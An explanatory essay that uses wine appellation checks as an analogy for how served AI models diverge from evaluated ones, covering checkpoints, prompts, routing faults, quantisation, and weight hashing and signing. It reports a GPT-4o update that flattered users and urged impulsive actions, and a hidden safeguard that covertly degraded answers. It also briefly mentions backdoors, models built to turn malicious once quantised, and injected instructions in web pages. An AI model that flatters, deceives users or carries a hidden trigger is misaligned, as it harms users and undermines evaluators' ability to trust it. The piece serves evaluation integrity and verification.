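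Whether two samples are the same wine still matters when inspectors tested the wine only in bulk, or when a buyer suspects that two bottles with the same lot number hold different wines. Tasting can't show this unless the wines are very different, but chemical analysis sometimes can.

### Chemical tests of identity

The cheapest test would use existing figures. A Côtes de Bourg operator declares an analysis of each bottling, and an approved laboratory later measures the same quantities in some of the bottles. Quali-Bordeaux's plan has no step for comparing the two sets of results, although it doesn't appear to prevent this.

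Like the laboratory check under the agrément, such a comparison would be better at showing a difference than at proving a match. Alcohol hardly changes in a closed bottle, so ageing would be unlikely to explain a gap of half a percentage point between the declared and measured values. Sulphur dioxide declines with time, so a lower reading might not indicate a different wine. The earlier Rhône plan would have distinguished wines somewhat better, because its laboratories also measured pH and, for red wines, colour intensity and an index of polyphenols (the compounds responsible for colour and tannin).

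The comparison would also be rare at present rates. For the grade A operator with 16 bottlings, the chance that inspectors both sample and analyse a given lot is 25% × 10%, or 2.5%. On average, this operator would have one bottling analysed every two and a half years.

Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) gives a much more detailed profile. The instrument places the wine in a strong magnetic field and records how its hydrogen atoms respond to radio waves. Each atom's response depends on the molecule it belongs to, so a single spectrum contains information about dozens of compounds. Godelmann and colleagues applied the method to about 600 German wines in *Targeted and Nontargeted Wine Analysis by 1H NMR Spectroscopy* (2013). Their statistical models identified the grape variety correctly about 95% of the time and the growing region about 89% of the time.

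Those results are good for research but poor for enforcement. A method that assigns 11% of bottles to the wrong region would raise 110 false alarms for every 1,000 genuine bottles tested. An inspector could use the result to decide where to look next, but would need other evidence before accusing a producer.

Isotope tests have narrower uses. Isotopes are forms of an element that differ in mass, and their proportions in wine depend partly on the water the vines took up and on the source of the sugar that became alcohol. Laboratories use hydrogen and carbon isotopes in the alcohol to detect added beet or cane sugar, and oxygen isotopes in the water to detect dilution. European laboratories also compare suspect wines with a databank of genuine wines from each harvest. The method can distinguish wines from regions with different climates, but wines from two estates a few kilometres apart may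 have almost the same ratios in the same year.

A study of Bordeaux wines suggests that finer distinctions are possible. In *Predicting Bordeaux red wine origins and vintages from raw gas chromatograms*, Schartner and colleagues (2023) analysed the compounds that evaporate from 80 wines made by seven estates. Their software identified the estate almost perfectly, but the vintage only about half the time. Seven estates is a small sample, and a wine from an estate outside it would be a harder test of the method.

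All of these accuracy figures come from sorting wines into known groups. Deciding whether a bottle contains the same wine as a reference bottle is easier. An inspector can do this without a model of the whole region by knowing how much bottles from one lot normally differ after similar storage. The French plans already require bottlers to keep reference bottles. The plans would also need to require that someone independent hold these bottles and that they be compared with bottles bought in shops.

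### Bottle checks in Germany and Wales

Germany still tests every quality wine. The producer sends bottles and a laboratory analysis to a state testing office, normally after bottling, and a panel tastes the wine blind. If the wine passes, the producer prints an official test number, the *Amtliche Prüfungsnummer*, on the label. The number identifies the testing office, the bottler, the application and the year.

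A German buyer can therefore trace a bottle to a particular test, which the name of a French appellation does not allow. But the producer supplies the samples, and a dishonest producer could print the same number on the labels of another wine. Officials can look for this by comparing a bottle from a shop with the bottles that the testing offices keep of the wine they tested.

The Welsh scheme for wines with a protected name requires an analysis after bottling. The laboratory therefore tests the finished product, including any sulphur dioxide the producer added just before bottling. As in France, the results show whether the wine meets the limits but would identify a particular wine only loosely.

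Of these systems, the German one ties a test most closely to a named product, and the French one gives the producer the least say in which bottles are tested. An inspector could combine the two features by taking bottles from stock at random and issuing a number for that lot alone. Inspectors could do much the same with AI models after release.

### Whether to keep the tasters

Some critics would drop the tasting. wineanorak's *Appellations don't need tasting panels* (2019) argues that an appellation should above all guarantee that the place, vintage and grape on the label are true. In this view, panels cause serious producers a lot of trouble but still pass plenty of mediocre wines. It also argues that some tasters lack international experience or invent faults, and that others are hostile to natural wines and use their position to impose a style.

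The article's main evidence is Australia, which abolished the tasting panel that approved wines for export. The article says this had no effect on quality but gives no figures. The Australian panel also decided whether a wine could leave the country, whereas a French panel judges whether it is typical of its place. According to the article, French producers whose wine fails can still sell it as Vin de France, sometimes at a higher price than wines with the appellation. In Ontario, producers whose wine fails lose a 30% government rebate.

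The best reply is in the same article, which concedes that tasting for typicity may be justified in long-established appellations such as Sancerre and Chablis, where buyers have clear expectations of style. Documents about grapes and yields can't show that a wine has the style buyers expect. The Côtes de Bourg procedure also limits what a prejudiced taster can do. Four of the five tasters must vote to reject a wine, they must choose faults from a published list, and the operator can appeal. These safeguards give less protection to an unusual wine that all five tasters dislike for the same reason, so the objection still partly holds for such wines.

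Ending the tastings would do little harm to identity checks, because tasters cannot carry them out. The checks would suffer if inspectors also stopped collecting bottles, since their visits to the bottling line and the stockroom connect the test to the wine on sale. An appellation that gave up its tasting panel could keep those visits and spend the money saved on analysing more than one sampled lot in ten.

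## How a served model comes to differ from the evaluated one

A French inspector who takes bottles from stock tests the wine that customers buy. Most published AI evaluations are closer to the old tasting from the tank, because developers run them before release and the service can change afterwards. A difference can enter at seven main points between the evaluation and an answer on a user's screen:

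1. The developer trains the model further and releases a later checkpoint.
2. Engineers quantise the weights, which means storing them at lower numerical precision to save memory and cost.
3. The provider adds or edits a system prompt, or changes the filters around the model.
4. The provider chooses how long the model reasons before answering and which tools it can use.
5. Routing software sends the request to a particular group of servers, or to another model.
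6. Engineers change the serving software or the chips, or one of these develops a fault.
7. Another company runs the model on its own machines.

### Later checkpoints

OpenAI's o3 changed a great deal between its first public test and its release. In December 2024, OpenAI let the ARC Prize Foundation test a preview. The foundation is a nonprofit that sets puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. According to its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the preview solved 75.7% of a semi-private set of puzzles within the leaderboard's cost limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

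After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize published new results in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort, it gave no answer to seven of the 100 puzzles, which counted as wrong. Solving all seven would have raised its score only to 60%. At high effort it answered only 37 puzzles, so ARC Prize left that result off the leaderboard.

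OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview ARC Prize had tested. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and product use, added the ability to read images and allowed it less computing per answer. The preview's training had also included 75% of the puzzle dataset, while the released model had no direct training on it. The scores can't show how much each of these differences contributed to the fall. On 16 April, ARC Prize added a notice to its December post to inform readers that the old score did not apply to the product.

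Meta's Llama 4 Maverick also reached the public in a different version from the one that earned its best-known score. In April 2025, Meta entered a version on LMArena (now Arena), a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and it ranked second. The standard downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The 30-place gap overstates the difference, because many models on the site had almost the same score.

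The difference became known when testers noticed that Maverick did worse elsewhere than on LMArena, even with Meta's recommended system prompt. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The version Meta entered had given longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised for human preference.

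Meta had disclosed part of this. Its launch announcement, quoted by Willison, credited the score to an "experimental chat version", and the entry's name included "Experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, but that Meta did not tell readers the results differed from the downloadable model's. Despite that headline, the evidence better supports a charge of incomplete disclosure than one of deliberate deception.

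Private testing can also inflate a published score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found 43 private models from Meta on two LMArena leaderboards, 27 of them on the overall leaderboard. If a developer tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the highest score, that score will be about two standard errors too high on average. The count of Meta's models does not show how many were candidates for the same release.

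Arena has since tightened its rules. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a provider that wants an early public listing must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. Developers may still test several variants anonymously, but Arena marks a score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes after the release. Using these later votes is much like testing a bottle taken from stock, and it also removes the advantage of a lucky early score. However, the provider may choose the system prompt for the test, so users elsewhere may get the same weights with different instructions.

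OpenAI kept the name GPT-4o while changing the model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. After the April 2025 update, the model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed this behavior to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

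OpenAI had tested this version before launch. The automated tests and a trial with a small number of users generally looked good, but no test in the launch process specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The company did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, a GPT-4o user could have been served the old model, the new one, and the new one with an altered prompt. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that researchers who had evaluated GPT-4o a few days before the update could not know whether their findings still applied. OpenAI had tested the version it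 released, but its tests missed the problem.

### Snapshots in system cards

Some system cards, the reports developers publish on a model's tests and safeguards, specify which snapshot was tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, states that evaluations are "from the final snapshots" unless otherwise specified. The phrase implies that these are the released models, but readers have to trust Anthropic on this. Outside evaluators tested "different iterations of the model", some with harmlessness training and some without.

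Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have "identical model weights". Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic offers Mythos to vetted customers with some of these relaxed. Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos, so the public uses the same weights that were tested, but with more filters around them. The card lists the configuration used in each test, and a reader who skips this information could easily apply a result to the wrong product.

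OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, warns that its comparison scores for older models "may reflect later versions of those models" and can differ from the scores OpenAI published at launch. OpenAI also ran its main tests of harmful requests "without system-level safeguards", to check the behaviour of the model itself. On 22 September it corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the original test.

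OpenAI named two of the checkpoints it had tested for o1, an earlier reasoning model: "o1-near-final-checkpoint" and "o1-dec5-release". It warned in *Scope of testing* that production results "may vary slightly" with system updates, final parameters and the system prompt. OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied because later training had made only incremental improvements, such as better formatting.

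This argument is reasonable for dangerous knowledge, since training a model on formatting is unlikely to teach it much biology. It is weaker for behaviour, because the GPT-4o update also came from further training of an existing model, and OpenAI expected that change to be subtle too.

### Prompts and filters

A provider can change a model's behaviour without altering its weights. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In Anthropic's tests on claude.ai, its chat service, safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests. In the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported some worse responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement on child safety, but said that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had "largely dealt with" these problems.

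These improved results apply to the model with that prompt. A company that builds its own service on Claude writes its own instructions, so it can't assume the same behaviour. Anthropic could also lose some of the improvement if it later edits the prompt for an unrelated reason.

On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to make answers less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the model's code worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

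Filters and other safeguards can also act on a small share of requests. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that made the model less effective at helping people develop frontier language models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a system card passage that lists possible methods, such as modifying the prompt and using "steering vectors", adjustments to the model's internal numerical values as it runs. The model would still answer, and the user would not see that the safeguard had acted.

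Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, which would barely change an average over all requests. But an outside evaluator measuring how well Fable 5 could help with AI research might have triggered it on many questions, and would then have underestimated the model without knowing why. After researchers protested, Anthropic decided to make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's admission that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

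### Reasoning effort and tools

Many current models can use more or less computing to answer a question, and changing this setting can affect results as much as changing the model. On ARC Prize's puzzles, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 21% at low effort and just over 40% at medium. A developer who chose the cheaper, low-effort setting would have had a product that solved about half as many.

Providers can also change a product's default settings. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because long reasoning made the program appear frozen. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the weights and the API, which programmers use to send requests directly, stayed the same. A benchmark run through the API would have missed the change.

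OpenAI published scores for GPT-6 Astra that were "the maximum at any effort", as Fortune (2026) reported in September. These scores are a poor guide to performance at the default setting, particularly if different tests peaked at different effort levels.

Tools also change what a test needs to cover. A model with web search can look up facts it would otherwise get wrong, but it also reads pages that may contain hidden instructions from an attacker. Testing the model without search would measure neither effect.

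### Routing to other models and servers

Some routing is deliberate and public. When Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request about biology or cybersecurity, Anthropic's products could pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains how this complicated independent testing. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. The API refused flagged requests, and evaluators could either count a refusal as a failure or send the question to Opus 4.8.

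Evaluators therefore had to decide what to measure, and they had two legitimate options. A "pure" score excluded answers from the substitute, Opus 4.8, to estimate Fable 5's own ability. A "practical" score included refusals and the substitute's answers, so it was closer to what a customer would receive.

Routing can also go wrong by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

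An average score would have hidden the fault at first. Suppose the wrong servers cut a model's score on a benchmark from 80% to 60%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall score would fall by 0.16 points, which few benchmarks could detect. With 16% misrouted, it would fall by 3.2 points.

Individual users' experiences differed greatly, because a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to have follow-up requests sent there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. A tester could have found a serious problem that a colleague running the same test did not see.

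### Faults in software and hardware

The other two faults affected how the servers computed answers. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and aims for the same quality on all of them. On 25 August 2025, it misconfigured some TPU servers, and a few users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

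The third fault arose in the step that picks each token (a word or part of a word). The model assigns each possible token a probability, and the software ranks the tokens. Claude computed these probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but Google's compiler, the program that translates the code for the chip, converted some of the calculations to 32-bit. Two steps that should have identified the same token as most probable could then identify different ones, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable token altogether.

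Anthropic worked around this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The removal exposed another bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together). The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, although the weights had not changed.

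Users noticed the problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. The company ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried changes on small groups first, but these checks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

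Even so, Anthropic's tests did not at first reproduce the problems in Claude Code in the spring of 2026. The three problems were the change to effort, the change to the system prompt, and a caching fault that Anthropic fixed on 10 April. They affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like the result of a general, inconsistent decline.

### Models on other companies' machines

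When another company hosts a model, its engineers make their own choices at most of these points. Soon after Llama 4's release, users reported that its quality varied between services. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, attributed this to hosts "needing to stabilize implementations", which he expected to take several days. The Decoder quotes his explanation but reports no test of it. Some of the complaints were about the customised LMArena version instead.

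Anthropic's 2025 faults are better evidence, because the company measured some of them on each platform. Misrouting affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect either platform. An evaluator who tested Claude through Google in late August 2025 would probably have found nothing wrong, while some of Anthropic's direct customers were getting corrupted text.

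### Disclosed change, accident or substitution

It helps to ask of each case whether the provider meant to change the service, and when users could learn about it.

| Case | Intended change? | When users could learn of it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 2024–25 | Yes | At release | Disclosed change |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 2025 | Yes | Partly at launch, more fully after testers complained | Incompletely disclosed change |
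| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes, but not the sycophancy | After the update had reached users | Undisclosed substitution at first |
| Claude serving faults, 2025 | No | After Anthropic's investigation | Accident |
| Fable 5's hidden safeguard, 2026 | Yes | In the system card, but not in the affected answers | Disclosed policy, hidden in use |

The GPT-4o update counts as substitution because OpenAI served a different model under the name of one that people had already evaluated. The term does not imply dishonesty here, and nothing in OpenAI's explanation for not announcing the update suggests that it wanted to deceive anyone. The Claude Code problems of 2026 don't fit a single category, because two came from deliberate changes with unexpected effects and the third came from a fault.

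Some cases cannot be classified. Reports in late December 2025 revealed that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, could generate sexualised images of minors. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

None of these cases shows a provider secretly selling a cheaper model as a more expensive one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons a provider might do so. A smaller or quantised model costs less to run, and a busy provider might send requests to whichever variant has spare capacity. Showing that a particular company has done this takes more than a motive, and usually requires testing the outputs.

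### When a small change alters a safety result

Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, looks like a minor change. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 70 gigabytes at 8 bits. The rounding alters most of the weights slightly, which shifts the probabilities of the tokens the model might produce.

A simplified calculation shows why the effect on refusals can be negligible or substantial. Suppose a model can begin its answer to a harmful request in only two ways, by refusing or by complying. Let m be the difference between the scores it gives to these two options. The standard formula for turning scores into probabilities then gives

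probability of refusal = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ).

Suppose quantisation lowers m by 0.5. The probability of refusing an obviously harmful request, with m at 6, would fall from 99.75% to 99.59%. For an ambiguous request, with m at 0.5, it would fall from 62% to 50%. These figures are invented, and rounding could just as well raise m and make the model refuse more often.

A test of obvious requests would probably miss this change. In 1,000 such requests, the original model would comply about 2.5 times on average and the quantised one about 4 times, a difference that could easily be chance. In a million, the averages would be roughly 2,500 and 4,100. A test of ambiguous requests would reveal the change much sooner. OpenAI built some of its tests for GPT-6 Astra around conversations that earlier models had handled badly, which should make them more sensitive to small changes. As the company notes, the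 error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary traffic.

Some evidence suggests that quantised models write much like the originals. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the outputs of four models from those of their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 training samples for each version. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same approach had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. But the experiment covered ordinary conversation, and two models with the same style could still respond differently to a few dangerous requests. Cai and colleagues also warn that quantisation might affect safety.

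A small change also matters more when the original result was close to a limit. If a company requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 30% on a test of dangerous skills, a shift from 29% to 31% would trigger that requirement, but a shift from 5% to 6% would not. A change as large as o4-mini's, from 21% to just over 40%, would cross the limit with no change to the weights.

A model's score can also change because the tester revised the scoring. In April 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis began accepting answers in the form "The best answer is A" on two multiple-choice tests. Meta's Llama 4 Scout rose from 36 to 43 on the firm's overall index, while the larger Maverick rose only from 49 to 50. The Decoder attributes both increases to the revised scoring. Someone who saw only Scout's two scores might have concluded that Meta had released a better model.

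## Version names, weight hashes and signatures

### Aliases and snapshots

Providers often change a service without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Developers who want to avoid this can request a snapshot by name instead of using an alias, which points to whichever version the provider currently assigns to it.

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* gives examples of aliases and snapshots. The alias "claude-sonnet-4-5" points to the model's most recent dated snapshot, such as "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929". Starting with the 4.6 generation, snapshot names omit the date, so "claude-sonnet-4-6" looks like an alias but is a snapshot. A reader who doesn't know this rule can't tell which undated names may later point to a different snapshot.

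Google classes its Gemini model names as stable, preview, latest or experimental. It switches "gemini-flash-latest" to each new release of that model after two weeks' notice by email. It recommends stable names for most products, but promises only that stable models "usually don't change".

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, snapshots let developers "lock in a specific version", but the only snapshot listed for the model is the undated "gpt-6-astra". GPT-4o had both dated snapshots and an undated alias, so developers who rely on the Astra name should watch for a dated version, which would turn that name into an alias. OpenAI's *API Overview* recommends pinned versions but also advises developers to run their own evaluations.

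Even a snapshot name fixes only part of the service. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, but it may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the software that picks each token), so "configuration" evidently doesn't cover everything it deploys. It tells users that if a stable ID starts behaving differently, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

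### A test of OpenAI's system_fingerprint

As another clue for developers, OpenAI's older programming interface, Chat Completions, can return a short code called system_fingerprint with each answer. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes the code as representing "the backend configuration that the model runs with".

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether this code could identify an evaluated system. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 codes, 11,600 for each of six model names, in batches of 100 requests. They kept the prompt, settings, account and network address the same throughout, so any variation came from OpenAI's side.

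| Requested name | Distinct codes | Share of the commonest code |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

The chance that two randomly picked answers have the same code is at most the share of answers with the most common code. That share is 18.8% for the steadiest name in the table, so an evaluator who compared the codes of two answers from the same two months would usually have found a difference.

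Some names shared many codes, though. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to that snapshot. The alias gpt-4.1 shared 156 codes with its own dated snapshot. The May and November 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o shared none with any other name. The code therefore seems to depend partly on the model and partly on something that changes much more often.

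Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that system_fingerprint is not a stable reference, even for dated version names, and their figures support this. But the figures do not show that OpenAI changed the weights, because OpenAI has not published what goes into the fingerprint.

In vLLM, an open-source server program, the same weights can produce many codes. Its version of the field combines the program's version number, the way the server divides the model among chips, and a short hash of settings that include the model's identity and quantisation. Updating the program, or spreading the same weights over eight chips instead of four, would change the code. OpenAI's field may work differently, but ordinary maintenance could explain much of the variation.

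An operator of vLLM can also replace the code with any text or switch it off, so the field is only a statement by the operator that users cannot check. OpenAI now marks system_fingerprint as deprecated, and Ristea and Mavroudis found that OpenAI's newer Responses interface does not include it.

### Hashing a set of weights

A hash is a short value computed from a file. It is harder to misuse than a provider's code or the German test number on a wine label, because anyone who has the file can recompute the hash and compare. SHA-256, a common method, always produces a 256-bit hash, and the chance that two different files have the same one is negligible.

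Large models come in many files, so engineers hash them in steps:

1. They fix the file format. In safetensors, a common format for weights, a file starts with a header that describes its contents. The format's documentation on docs.rs allows extra spaces at the end of the header. Two files with identical weights can therefore have different hashes.
2. They fix the order of the pieces, since the same pieces in another order give a different result.
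3. They hash each piece. The pieces can be whole files, parts of very large files or single layers of the model, and several machines can share the work.
4. They join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, then repeat this until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root.
5. They publish the root.

Suppose a model has four weight files. The hash of files 1 and 2 together is H(h₁ ‖ h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the hashes of the two files, ‖ means "followed by" and H is the hash function. The root is the hash of the two pair hashes, again joined in order. The table shows which hashes change when somebody alters one weight in file 3. The four-character values are invented, and real SHA-256 hashes have 64 characters.

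| | Original | File 3 altered |
|---|---|---|
| File 1 | 4f1c | 4f1c |
| File 2 | a907 | a907 |
| File 3 | 62de | d83b |
| File 4 | 1b55 | 1b55 |
| Files 1 and 2 | c3e0 | c3e0 |
| Files 3 and 4 | 7a19 | 05f4 |
| Root | 9d42 | e68c |

A buyer who downloads the altered model gets the root hash e68c instead of the published 9d42, so they know that something is different. If the publisher also provides the other hashes, the buyer can find the altered file by working down the tree. The hash for files 1 and 2 matches, but the hash for files 3 and 4 does not, and of those two only file 3 has the wrong hash.

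The tree also lets someone check one file without the rest. To show that file 2 belongs to the model, the publisher supplies the hash of file 1 and the hash for files 3 and 4, and the buyer computes the root from these and file 2. With 1,024 files, the publisher would need only ten hashes.

The choice of pieces affects what the root covers. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes hashing the weights layer by layer. A root computed from those hashes would stay the same if someone repackaged the weights with a different header, but it would not cover the files that set up the model or convert text into tokens. A root computed over all the files covers those too, but changes when any file is repackaged.

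### What a signature adds

A hash alone does not show who published it. An attacker who replaces a model on a download site could also replace the hash next to it. To prevent this, the publisher signs the hash with a private key that only the publisher holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, adopted a standard format for these signatures. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signature covers a list of all the model's files and their hashes. The signature is a separate file, so publishers do not have to alter the model.

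Signing the whole list protects the combination of files. If a publisher signed each file separately, someone could mix genuine files from two versions and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the check on a small IBM model, Granite 3.2 2B. After signing, the tester deletes one settings file without changing the weights, and verification fails.

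A private key can leak, or an employee can misuse it. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces both risks by replacing long-lived keys with certificates that last just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the developer's training software proves its identity to Sigstore, gets a certificate and signs the model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log. Users receive proof of the log entry with the model, so they can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

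A company can watch the log for models that someone has signed in its name without permission. Anyone who gave different users different models while pretending they were the same would also leave a trace, because each model would need its own log entry, but someone would have to look for it. Google, which helped develop the signing software, says the log makes this deception impossible, which is slightly too strong.

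The log's date is as useful as the signature for linking a test to a product. A developer who logs a checkpoint's hash before an evaluation cannot later pass off another file as the one tested. The log entry serves the same purpose as the control bottle that Certipaq's agent takes away from a Rhône cellar.

The timing of the signature also determines what it protects. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing as soon as training ends, and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model just before publishing it in its NGC catalogue, so these signatures would not reveal a change made earlier.

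What a signature proves also depends on who signs. NVIDIA's example of a signed model is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but a buyer would need a hash or signature from Meta to confirm that they match Meta's release. In an experiment on Google's model-sharing site Kaggle, OpenSSF had models signed automatically at upload, which is convenient but does not protect the files before then.

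### Signed test results

Evaluators can use the same method for their results. The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance allows signed claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a particular test. An evaluator could sign the statement that the model with root 9d42 scored 41%, and anyone who downloaded the model could check whether the score applied to their copy. In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, this claim is bound, because the root refers to the same files wherever and whenever someone uses it.

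The signature shows who made the claim, but the claim can still be wrong. The Coalition leaves users to decide which signers to trust, and to stop trusting any who make false claims. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) points out that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a rare input sets off. If the backdoor was in the model before anyone signed it, the signature will still be valid.

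This arrangement works best for models that anyone can download. The developer of a closed model can publish a root, but outsiders cannot recompute it without the files. Neither can an evaluator who tested the model over the internet, so a root in the evaluator's report would only repeat what the developer supplied. It would still commit the developer to one set of files, which a court or regulator could later demand to see.

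### The limits of a weight hash

A hash identifies a file, but the user of a hosted service receives only answers and has no file to check against the hash. A provider could therefore publish the correct hash for the evaluated model and load a cheaper model on its servers. Confirming that a server has loaded the right weights takes evidence from the server itself, such as hardware attestation.

Honest providers can use hashes to avoid accidentally loading the wrong model. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking the files immediately before a server reads them into memory. At one gigabyte per second, a single process would hash a 140-gigabyte model in under two and a half minutes, which is little time compared with running the model. Outsiders still have to trust the provider to run the check.

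Sharif proposes that the server also sign every answer. The signature would cover hashes of the question, the answer and the weights, along with the time. A provider could not later deny having given the answer or named those weights. But the provider's own software fills in the weight hash, so a dishonest provider could sign a false one. The signature would be useful in a dispute, like an invoice that names the goods. Sharif was the proposal's only author and wrote that no production system yet offered per-answer signing. The proposal expired in October 2026.

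Hashes also change completely after harmless changes to a file, such as converting weights to another format or rounding them to 8 bits. Nobody can tell from the old and new root hashes whether the provider rounded the weights slightly or replaced the model. The Coalition therefore asks for a new signature after every conversion.

Sharif proposes connecting the files with a record of the hashes of the original and quantised weights, the conversion tool and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. An auditor with both files could check the errors. If the tool always gives the same output for the same input, the auditor could also repeat the conversion and compare hashes.

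A record like this shows that one file came from the other, but the two may still behave differently. Sharif cites research on models that appear harmless at full precision and become malicious when quantised, an attack that succeeded 88.7% of the time. Even with an accurate conversion record, an evaluation of the original would miss the danger. Evaluators should test the quantised version if that is what users will get.

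The opposite problem arises when the service changes but the weights stay the same. A new system prompt, a stricter filter or a different routing rule does not change the weight hash. The hash also would not have changed in August 2025, when Anthropic's software sent Claude requests to the wrong servers.

### A manifest for the whole service

To cover these changes, a provider could keep a manifest, a list of everything that shapes an answer, with a hash or value for each entry. Parts of it already exist. Tan and colleagues recommend recording library versions, the chip type and a hash of the software image (the packaged program and its dependencies) for training runs, and the same details are useful for servers. Sharif's deployment record ties a weight hash to a particular deployment and its hardware, but has no entry for the system prompt, filters or routing. A fuller manifest might look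 like this:

| Part | What to record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Root of the files the servers load, after any quantisation | Different chips may need different formats |
| System prompt | Hash of the text | Some of the text, such as the date, may vary |
| Filters | Hashes of their weights, and their thresholds | Providers may need to change them quickly |
| Tools and documents | Tool versions, and a root for any fixed document collection | Live web pages change constantly |
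| Answer settings | Reasoning effort, sampling settings and length limits | Users choose some of these |
| Software and hardware | Hash of the software image, driver versions and chip type | Several combinations may run at once |
| Routing | The rules, and a manifest for every model a request can reach | The route may depend on traffic or on the user |

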